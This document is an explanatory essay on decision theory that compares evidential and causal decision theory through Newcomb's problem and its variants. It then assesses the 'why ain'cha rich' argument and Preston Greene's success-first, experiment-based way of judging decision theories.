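# Success-first decision theory, and whether judging decision theories by their success is a substantive or a verbal matter

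## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is not certain what each of her options will lead to. The main theories lead to the same act in most everyday choices, but to different acts in a small family of strange cases, most of which involve someone who can predict what the agent will do. Success-first decision theory is one approach to those disagreements. The philosopher Preston Greene, who named it, holds that a way of deciding is rational because agents who use it tend to do well. To judge whether that is a good test, we first need to know what an agent should do according to each rival theory, and why the theories differ.

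### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On both standard theories, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility.

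The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility have to depend on the act, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds numbers to the case. Studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without study 5, and failing without study −2. Not studying is therefore better whether she passes or fails. But suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Then she should study, because studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

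Evidential and causal decision theorists both accept that result. They disagree about what "the probability of passing if she studies" means. The exam example does not reveal the disagreement, because studying is both a sign that she will pass and a cause of her passing.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that the rational act is the one that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Its formula uses ordinary conditional probability:

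EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over all states S, and P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is how confident the agent would be in S if she learned that she had done A.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that the rational act is the one expected to cause the best results. One common version of its formula is:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Here "A > S" means "if I did A, S would be the case". When the act has no influence on the state, P(A > S) equals the probability of S for every act. Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula with the two-box puzzle in mind in his *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972. Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed it into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Other causal theorists have written the formula differently, but the versions agree about the cases that follow.

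### The problem and its arithmetic

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected her to one-box and is empty if the predictor expected her to two-box. Nothing she does now will change what is in the boxes. She knows all of this, and she cares only about money, so dollars can stand in for utility.

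| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT evaluates each act using the probability that the opaque box is full given that act, which is 99% for one-boxing and 1% for two-boxing.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

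So an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent starts from the fact that her act does not influence what is in the opaque box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out her reasoning with p as the probability that the box is full, and she uses the same p to calculate the expected utility of taking one box and of taking both.

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000
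- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for any value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

When a CDT agent knows she will take both boxes, the two theories agree on the value of two-boxing and disagree on the value of one-boxing. She realises that the predictor has probably foreseen her choice, so she sets p at about 1%, and both formulas then value two-boxing at $11,000. The causal formula values one-boxing at $10,000, because the box is probably empty and leaving the thousand would not fill it. The evidential formula values it at $990,000, because an agent who takes one box nearly always has a full box in front of her. Stalnaker accepted that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, and that someone who has taken one should bet on it. He saw no ground for regret in this,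 because choosing differently would have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts.

### The dominance argument

One can argue for two-boxing without probabilities. An act dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In the table above, two-boxing (the bottom row) pays $1,000 more than one-boxing (the top row) in each column, so it dominates.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the argument by having the agent imagine a friend who helped to fill the boxes and knows what is in them. The friend will signal her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, since even if it is empty she at least gets the thousand. So before any signal arrives, the agent knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, and it seems perverse to do the opposite.

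Evidential decision theorists reply that the same dominance reasoning misled the student. Not studying was better in each column of her table too, but the argument failed because whether she passed was not independent of whether she studied. Everyone agrees that dominance needs states that are independent of the act, but "independent" has two readings. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the act, which is all that CDT requires. They are not probabilistically independent of it, since the chance of a full box is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing, and for EDT that rules the argument out. An evidential theorist can also redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", whose probabilities do not vary with the act. If the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the predictor is wrong,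 one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so neither act dominates.

Causal theorists think this reply confuses a sign with a cause. Studying makes the student more likely to pass, whereas leaving $1,000 on the table makes nothing happen. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat a mere sign of a good state as a reason to act. The standard illustration is smoking. Suppose smoking did not cause cancer, but a gene caused both cancer and the urge to smoke. In the textbook chapter's toy version, smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% if one smokes and 20% if one does not. The evidential expected utility of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so an agent who follows EDT gives up a harmless pleasure because it is a sign of the gene.

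Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". The gene works by producing a desire, which the agent can notice. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no new evidence about her genes, so EDT permits her to smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence can also make EDT recommend taking both boxes, which is a drawback for anyone who liked EDT because it one-boxes.

I think the dominance argument is weaker than it first looks, though the intuition about the friend is not. The formal principle of dominance can't settle the dispute, because each side applies it only after deciding which kind of independence matters, which is what they disagree about.

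### Three variants

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. A CDT agent defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does, and both leave with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her own cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

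Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner gets a million dollars if and only if the other declines a thousand, so each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Let q be the agent's average confidence that prediction and act will match. By the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever q exceeds 0.5005. The other prisoner's choice therefore needs to be only a slightly better guide than a coin toss. Lewis used this against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction, since he thought prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". He himself would have taken the thousand however alike the prisoners were.

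In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change what is in them. An EDT agent also takes both, because she already knows that the large box is full, so leaving the $1,000 would bring no further good news. The predictor can foresee this, so agents of either kind will nearly always find the large box empty. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because if she could not see the contents, she would take only the large box and could expect it to be full.

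Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure with a life at stake. An agent is dying in the desert, and she values her life at $1,000,000. A driver, who can detect lies with 99% accuracy, offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay, because she has nothing to gain by it. An EDT agent would not pay either, because she already knows that she is safe and would only learn that she was $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

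Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a rival to both theories, regard the two problems as equivalent and attribute the difference to framing or to the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer. The second explanation seems more likely. A sense of debt to the driver is a reason to pay that is unrelated to prediction, and anyone who uses the case to test a decision theory has to set it aside.

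### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey put 100 questions to around 2,000 philosophers (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards two, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. Another 714 philosophers skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

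Specialists favor two boxes by a much wider margin. In a breakdown of the same survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one. The group had only 48 people, and the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from expertise and how much from who chooses to enter the field. The question was also about how many boxes to take, not which theory is correct, so someone who favors one box does not necessarily accept EDT.

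The two camps cannot settle the matter by appeal to expected utility either, since each calculates it differently. The decision theorist James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, describes such theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Two-boxing maximises expected utility from the causal perspective, and one-boxing does so from the evidential perspective. This leaves open the question of what standard would make one theory better than the other.

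## The argument that the rational should end up richer

One-boxers propose judging a decision theory by how well its followers do. In Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants only money, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. So one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis (1981), a two-boxer himself, discussed this challenge in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, and philosophers still use his title as the argument's name.

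### The premises

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers.
2. Everyone who faces the problem wants only money.
3. If people want only money, and one way of choosing foreseeably makes its followers richer than another, it is the more rational way to choose.
4. So one-boxing is more rational than two-boxing.

The first premise follows from the description of the case, so nobody has to run the experiment to establish it, as Wells (2019) points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

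The word "foreseeably" excludes luck. A two-boxer occasionally leaves with $1,001,000, but that does not make her wiser than the others. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica deals with luck by appealing to the long run, because the more often they play, the closer their average winnings are likely to come to the expected figures. This test is fair only if repeating the problem does not change it. If one-boxing today made the predictor expect one-boxing tomorrow, even Chloe would reconsider taking both boxes. Wells therefore supposes that the agents forget each round and always believe they are choosing only once.

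The second premise is a stipulation that prevents a two-boxer from replying that she got something better than money, such as the satisfaction of refusing to play along.

That leaves the third premise, which causal theorists reject. Few of them deny that rationality and success are connected, and Wells gives a case where the connection is plain. A fair coin toss determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and an agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 a month on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. The payers' losses are a sign that they are choosing badly. Causal theorists need to explain why the two-boxers' poverty is not also a sign of bad choices.

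### Riches for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper attributed one-boxers' greater wealth to the predictor's policy. If a predictor is accurate and richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, then irrational people will be rich. Lewis agreed that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since one-boxing does not cause the money to appear.

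But the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, and she need not have any view about whether they are irrational. Two-boxers add the claim that these people are irrational, which is what one-boxers dispute. So the reply shows that a two-boxer can explain why she ends up poorer without giving up her theory, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to accept the explanation.

Lewis saw this difficulty and asked whether one-boxers could at least agree that a good enough predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. To find out, he tried to construct a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if she expects the agent to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT.

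Suppose the choice EDT calls irrational is one-boxing. Then the million is almost certainly there if the agent takes one box and almost certainly missing if she takes both, so EDT recommends one-boxing, contradicting the supposition. If the irrational choice is instead two-boxing, the same reasoning leads to a contradiction. The remaining possibility is that EDT ranks the two choices equally. Then neither is irrational, so the box is always empty. But that makes two-boxing worth $1,000 more, so EDT does not rank them equally.

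The mirror-image problem is therefore impossible. An EDT agent can never be sure, while choosing, that the irrational choice is the one that will make her rich. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument ends in a "standoff". One-boxers can consistently hold that their riches prove a great deal, and two-boxers that those riches prove nothing.

### Unequal opportunities

Lewis also replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. This reply does not depend on calling anyone irrational, and Gallow notes that James Joyce makes it too.

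Wells develops it with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but an observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month a blue-eyed agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent takes both and gets $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is richer, but she gives up $1,000 every month, whereas the green-eyed agent could not have done better. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might similarly work from brain scans and fill the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. On Wells's view, that property would play the same role as blue eyes. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point by imagining a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT.

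An evidential theorist can accept both examples but deny that Newcomb's problem is like them. The agent in Bluecomb knows the color of her eyes, so taking one box would tell her nothing new about what is in it. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes there, as Wells acknowledges. The dinner guests have different options, so their choices are not comparable either. Gallow's Erica holds that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, a general condition that Gallow traces to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Erica thinks that she and Chloe meet this condition in Newcomb's problem.

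Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. Erica thinks a comparison is fair when the evidence is equal, while Chloe thinks the money on offer must be equal too. This disagreement repeats the dispute between EDT and CDT. The one-boxer deserves credit for the million if an agent deserves credit for whatever her act is good evidence of, but not if she deserves credit only for what her act causes. The argument therefore persuades only people who already accept something close to EDT's account of what an act is worth.

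Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* attacks the reply from unequal opportunities in another way. In a Frankfurt case, an agent does something of her own accord, but a hidden device would have made her do it if she had been about to do anything else. Many philosophers say that this agent had no opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says so cannot also say that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get the million. A causal theorist can accept this and conclude that the agent in the Frankfurt case did have the opportunity to act otherwise, so the argument is a problem only for causal theorists who already think she didn't.

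### Money received and money earned

Chloe still has to explain to Erica how rationality and riches are connected. She first tries comparing their choices over the same run of boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. But Chloe finds the opaque box full only one time in ten, so one-boxing would have averaged $100,000 in her run, $1,000 less than two-boxing. In Erica's run, two-boxing would have averaged $901,000, again $1,000 more than one-boxing.

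This attempt fails in a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor who is right 80% of the time leaves $100 behind the door she expects Chloe not to choose. If Chloe always chooses black, she averages $20, but she would have averaged $80 by choosing white with the money in the same places. So choosing black is irrational by Chloe's test. The doors are symmetrical, so choosing white is irrational too, and she has no rational choice.

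Chloe then tries to equalise opportunities in more elaborate ways, one of which is to calculate as though nobody could predict her. She gives that up because she knows that the predictor can. In the end she accepts that the two of them will face different runs of boxes, and asks how much each choice wastes:

Loss(A) = (what the alternative would average in the run that A's chooser faces) − (what A averages in that run)

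On this proposal, a choice is irrational if the alternative has a smaller loss. Each door has a loss of $60, so either is permissible. One-boxing has a loss of $1,000 and two-boxing a loss of −$1,000, so Chloe was right to take both boxes. She compares the one-boxer to an heir, whose fortune does not make him a good investor. In her view, creating wealth, rather than having it, is a sign of rationality.

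This costs her money in another game. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take Y, and is empty otherwise. People who take X average $10 but would have got $20 from Y, a loss of $10. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, a loss of $70. Chloe must take X because its loss is smaller, so on average she ends up with half as much as Erica, who takes Y.

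Her defense is that she had less money available and wasted less of it. This defense is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because her choice no longer pays more in every state. But two-boxers don't all have to choose as she does. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that CDT is now a family of theories, which agree about Newcomb's problem but differ on some cases where neither act dominates.

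### Cases in which EDT's followers end up poorer

The third premise applies beyond Newcomb's problem. If it is true, any case in which EDT's followers foreseeably end up poorer should count against EDT.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, followers of both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory nearly always find the large box empty. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that EDT's success in the original problem therefore does not generalise. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind could ask evidential and causal theorists alike why they aren't rich.

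Wells calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 for a blindfold that stops her from seeing inside the opaque box. She would pay that much because she expects $900,000 if she chooses without looking and only $101,000 if she looks. If the blindfold cost less than $799,000, she would still end up richer on average than a CDT agent, but poorer than someone who looks for free and takes only the opaque box whatever it contains.

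Erica has an answer to this case because her rule requires equal evidence. A person who can see a million dollars faces a different choice from a person who can see an empty box, so the first person's wealth does not show that the second was irrational.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) tried to find a case in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. A perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. Either way, she would rather learn that she had bet on the Red Sox, because she would gain $2 instead of $1 if she wins and lose $1 instead of $2 if she loses. So EDT always recommends the Red Sox, and its followers average 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. Arntzenius holds that CDT's followers always bet on the Yankees,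 which would earn them an average of $0.70 a game.

Ahmed and Price (2012) object in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails, but attributes the failure to confusing the point of view before the predictor's announcement with the one after it. Among people told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better, and the same is true among people told they will lose. Before the announcement the Yankees are the better bet, but EDT does not recommend the Red Sox then.

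CDT's advice is also less stable than the example requires. If an agent hears that she will lose her bet, and she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must expect the Yankees to lose. CDT then recommends betting on the Red Sox. Once she expects to do that, CDT recommends the Yankees again.

### Wells's case

Wells designed a case without these faults. It starts from the coin-toss box, with its $6,000 check or $4,000 invoice, which the agent can take for free or buy for $3,000. After the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor predicts whether she will buy it and sets a light according to this rule:

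| | Box holds the check | Box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects her to buy | On or off at random | Off |
| Predictor expects her to take it for free | On | On or off at random |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. For simplicity, suppose the predictor is never wrong.

If an EDT agent sees that the light is on, she reasons that buying the box would be a sign that the predictor expected her to buy it. In that row of the table, the light is on only if the box holds the check. Taking the box for free would put her in the other row, where the light is always on if the box holds the check and is on half the time if it holds the invoice, so the probability of a check would be 2/3.

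- Buy: $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000
- Take for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

If the light is off, buying would indicate a 1/3 probability of a check, and taking the box for free would indicate that it certainly holds the invoice.

- Buy: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667
- Take for free: −$4,000

So an EDT agent who looks will buy the box whatever she sees, and people who always buy lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent sees that buying costs her $3,000 more whatever is in the box. So she declines to pay the fee, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin decides what is in the box, so the two agents have the same chance of a check. Wells shows that the result also holds when the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

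Lewis's proof does not rule this case out, because nobody rewards either choice in advance. A defender of EDT might answer that its followers lose only because they cannot commit themselves at the start to taking the box for free. But CDT's followers cannot commit themselves either, and they gain, so Wells argues that this inability cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. He also offers a case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's but end up poorer. As Weatherson reports the objection, the two agents are in different situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. One expects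 to buy the box if she looks and the other expects not to, so they have different evidence about what will happen.

Weatherson replies that the same complaint would undo the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent thinks the opaque box is probably empty, and the EDT agent thinks it is probably full. This is a good reply if both agents know which theory they follow. But Newcomb's problem can also be stated for an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do. Wells's case can't be stated that way, because the fee is worth paying only for someone who foresees her later choice.

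Weatherson's own case avoids the objection. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon has predicted her strategy but has not seen the coin, and after hearing her he guesses how it landed. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
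| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "Up" on heads. On tails, EDT recommends "Down", which pays 44 when the demon has predicted it, whereas "Up" pays an average of 34 when he has predicted "Up". But an agent with this strategy reveals to the demon how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A causal theory that Gallow has defended recommends "Up" on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from what the agent says and must guess at random, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

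The two agents have the same evidence when the coin lands tails, which is the only time their theories disagree. The EDT agent does better on tails, by 44 to 34. She does worse on heads, when both agents say "Up", because the demon has foreseen what she would have said on tails. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, she would have the higher average, although neither theory's recommendation on tails depends on that payoff. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT cannot coherently use the argument from riches. He does not claim that his case establishes Gallow's theory, whose followers still end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

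### The restriction that EDT needs

Supporters of EDT can defend it against these cases by restricting the third premise to agents who have the same evidence when they choose. Among people who can see a full box, those who take both do better, and among people who have heard that they will lose their bet, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. But an act's average return among people with the same evidence is its expected utility according to EDT, as Wells observes of expected returns in Newcomb's problem. The restricted premise therefore amounts to an instruction to maximise EDT's expected utility, which no causal theorist has a reason to accept.

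Without the restriction, the premise counts against both standard theories, CDT and EDT. CDT's followers end up poorer than EDT's in the original problem, and in the transparent version followers of both theories end up poorer than someone who would leave the $1,000 behind. Anyone who still thinks that the rational should end up richer has to look for a third theory, as Greene does.

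## Greene's experimental approach

To decide whether a third theory is better than EDT and CDT, we need a way of comparing theories that doesn't assume either one is correct. Greene proposes comparing decision theories much as scientists compare medicines. Most of his chapter defends this method, and he evaluates particular theories only at the end.

### Inventing theories and testing them

Greene takes decision theory to be the study of how an agent can best achieve the goals she already has, whether selfish or moral. On this view, the theorist invents ways of making decisions, as an engineer would, and then tests how well they work, as a scientist would.

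A pharmacist tests a drug by giving it to some patients, controlling for other influences on the disease, and observing the results. The drug is her independent variable (what she changes) and the patients' health is her dependent variable (what she measures). She doesn't decide what counts as being cured. In decision theory, the dependent variable is how much the agent gets of whatever she values.

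The decision theorist's experiments are thought experiments, because a decision theory should work even in situations that nobody has ever faced, whereas a drug only has to work on one disease in the actual world. The theorist describes a problem and deduces how well different agents would do in it.

Decision theorists usually start from axioms, which are basic principles that seem hard to deny, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They derive a theory from the axioms and only then consider how well its followers would do. Greene instead finds out what works first, and then looks for principles that would explain it.

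Greene takes the idea from Thomas Schelling, who described a coordination game in 1960. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if their answers match. The two ways of matching are equally good, so according to standard game theory each player should pick at random, which wins the prize half the time. Real people do better because a large majority say "heads". If 80% of people did so, two people chosen at random would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a player who always said "heads" would win 80% of the time.

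Schelling called an answer like "heads" a focal point, an option on which people's expectations converge. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a partner in New York if the two could not communicate, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Such answers are hard to derive from axioms of rational choice. Schelling held that in these games "the best rule to be found, whatever its rationalization, is consequently a rational rule".

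Greene points out that even perfectly rational players would have the same difficulty in matching their answers without focal points. The example shows that a rule can be rational even if nobody has derived it from axioms, but not that success should override a principle people already accept. Once a player expects her partner to say "heads", EDT and CDT both recommend saying "heads" too. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxing violates a principle that causal theorists accept, so Greene needs a further argument there.

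### Changing the act or changing the theory

Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem from James Joyce. On Monday a psychologist stops an agent on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he predicted whether she would accept. If he predicted that she would refuse, he deposited $1,000,000 in her account, and otherwise he deposited nothing. Accepting the money corresponds to two-boxing and refusing it to one-boxing.

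Act efficacy is how good the results of a single act are. To measure it, we change the act and hold fixed everything the act does not influence, including Friday's deposit. Everyone who accepts then ends up $1,000 richer than if she had refused. The same is true if the psychologist first tells her whether he made the deposit, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

Theory efficacy is how good the results of using a whole decision theory are. To measure it, we change the agent's theory and let the psychologist make his prediction accordingly. Followers of a theory that recommends refusing then usually get the million, while followers of a theory that recommends accepting usually get only the thousand. The results are about the same in the transparent version, because the psychologist can also predict what an agent would do after learning about the deposit.

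Greene describes another experiment that yields EDT's recommendations. In this one, we compare the average winnings of people who perform each act, holding fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. This measures a correlation rather than an effect, as it would if the pharmacist compared people who happened to take a drug with people who didn't. An evidential theorist won't object, because she already denies that rational choice depends on causes.

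| What we compare | What happens to the prediction | Better choice in the original problem | Better choice in the transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of acts | It stays fixed | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Average winnings of people who perform each act | It varies in the original problem only | One box | Two boxes |
| Effects of decision theories | It varies with the theory | One box | One box |

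The first and last rows both measure effects, so someone who thinks that only causes matter can still favor one box. Greene concludes that, from a causal point of view, the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about which independent variable to use. He calls the usual debate about the two kinds of expected utility "a needless distraction". He also thinks the disagreement about the variable explains why each side finds the other so baffling. Frank Arntzenius, for instance, called people who would take only one transparent box "insane", which is how they look to someone who considers only the effects of acts.

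This is a helpful way to describe the dispute between two people who both care about causes, but it doesn't cover the whole dispute. An evidential theorist who takes one box in the original problem and two in the transparent version disagrees with both of them about whether causes are what matter. We also can't tell from the table which experiment measures rationality.

### The experimental resolution

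An experiment takes place in a particular situation, whereas a decision problem is usually defined by what the agent believes. If she has good reason to think a glass contains water, it may be rational for her to drink it even if it contains poison. Greene considers this the biggest obstacle to his approach, since it isn't obvious how to run an experiment on somebody's beliefs.

The difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem itself. Robert Nozick originally described a being "in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". An agent could have this confidence even if the being predicts poorly, in which case one-boxers may end up with nothing.

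Greene's solution is what he calls an experimental resolution, a situation that removes the effects of the agent's mistakes. There are three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs about her situation, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what.
2. Construct a situation in which those beliefs are accurate.
3. Work out how well different acts, or the followers of different theories, would do on average in that situation.

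In Newcomb's problem, the agent might be 99% confident that the prediction is right whichever choice she makes. We then imagine a predictor who is in fact right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and we calculate each group's average winnings. Philosophers who say that one-boxers tend to be richer are assuming a situation like this, even if they don't mention it, because the claim doesn't follow from the agent's confidence alone.

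The general method is to make the objective chances match the agent's probabilities. This may be difficult if she is divided between conflicting views about what would happen if she acted differently. Greene is optimistic that theorists can usually match them, but he doesn't think his approach depends on that. A person may need a special rule for gambles whose odds she doesn't know, but that is no reason to use the rule when she knows the odds. Similarly, the fact that some problems have no experimental resolution is no reason to ignore the results in problems that have one.

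He gives the example of Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper discussed. Death has predicted whether an agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting in the city he predicted. If she leans towards either city, she becomes confident that Death is there, so the other city looks safer. We can't construct a single situation in which to compare her acts, because her beliefs about where Death is keep changing.

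Comparing theories avoids this difficulty. If Death is nearly always right, almost everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the case doesn't favor any theory. If one city is more pleasant, the best theory recommends going there, since its followers have a nicer last day. In a variant by Arif Ahmed, the agent can pay $1 to let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict the coin. Half the people who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies, so the best theory recommends paying. It is less clear that paying is the best act, because going to Aleppo after a coin toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, except that it costs a dollar.

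### Conditions for a good test

Greene gives at least three conditions for an appropriate experimental resolution.

- **The agent's beliefs are accurate.** A flu treatment is no worse for failing to cure people who wrongly think they have the flu, and a decision theory is no worse for giving bad results when its follower is misinformed.
- **The agent has unlimited computing power.** She never makes a mistake in her calculations or runs out of time.
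- **The rewards do not refer to the theory she employs.** A demon who kills everyone who follows CDT doesn't show that CDT is a bad theory, just as a drug trial would tell us nothing about the drug if someone had poisoned all the patients who took it.

Newcomb's problem meets the last condition, because the predictor responds to the choice she expects and not to the theory behind it.

To study ordinary people, we can drop the condition about computing power. We then choose a set of problems, a level of cognitive ability and a time limit, and see which theory gives the best average results. Comparing acts in such a study would make little sense, because an act has the same effects however the agent arrived at it. Testing theories rather than acts would let us use the same kind of experiment for both ideal and ordinary agents, which Greene counts as an advantage.

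### The smoking lesion

A success-first theory might seem likely to give bad advice about smoking, since smokers in the standard example do worse than non-smokers. In Greene's version, Susan is deciding whether to smoke, and a lesion rather than a gene causes both smoking and cancer.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) supposes that 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. If half of a group of 1,000 people have the lesion, the group contains 500 smokers, of whom 450 have the lesion, and 500 non-smokers, of whom 50 have it. Someone who looked only at these figures would be alarmed to learn that she was a smoker.

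We would run a different experiment to find out what effects a decision theory has. We would give 500 people a theory that recommends smoking and 500 a theory that recommends abstaining, without regard to who has the lesion. About 250 people in each group would have it, so the two groups would get cancer at about the same rate. The only lasting difference would be that one group enjoys smoking. Changing Susan's act while keeping her theory the same would also leave her risk of cancer unchanged. Greene therefore concludes that smoking is rational whether we study acts or theories.

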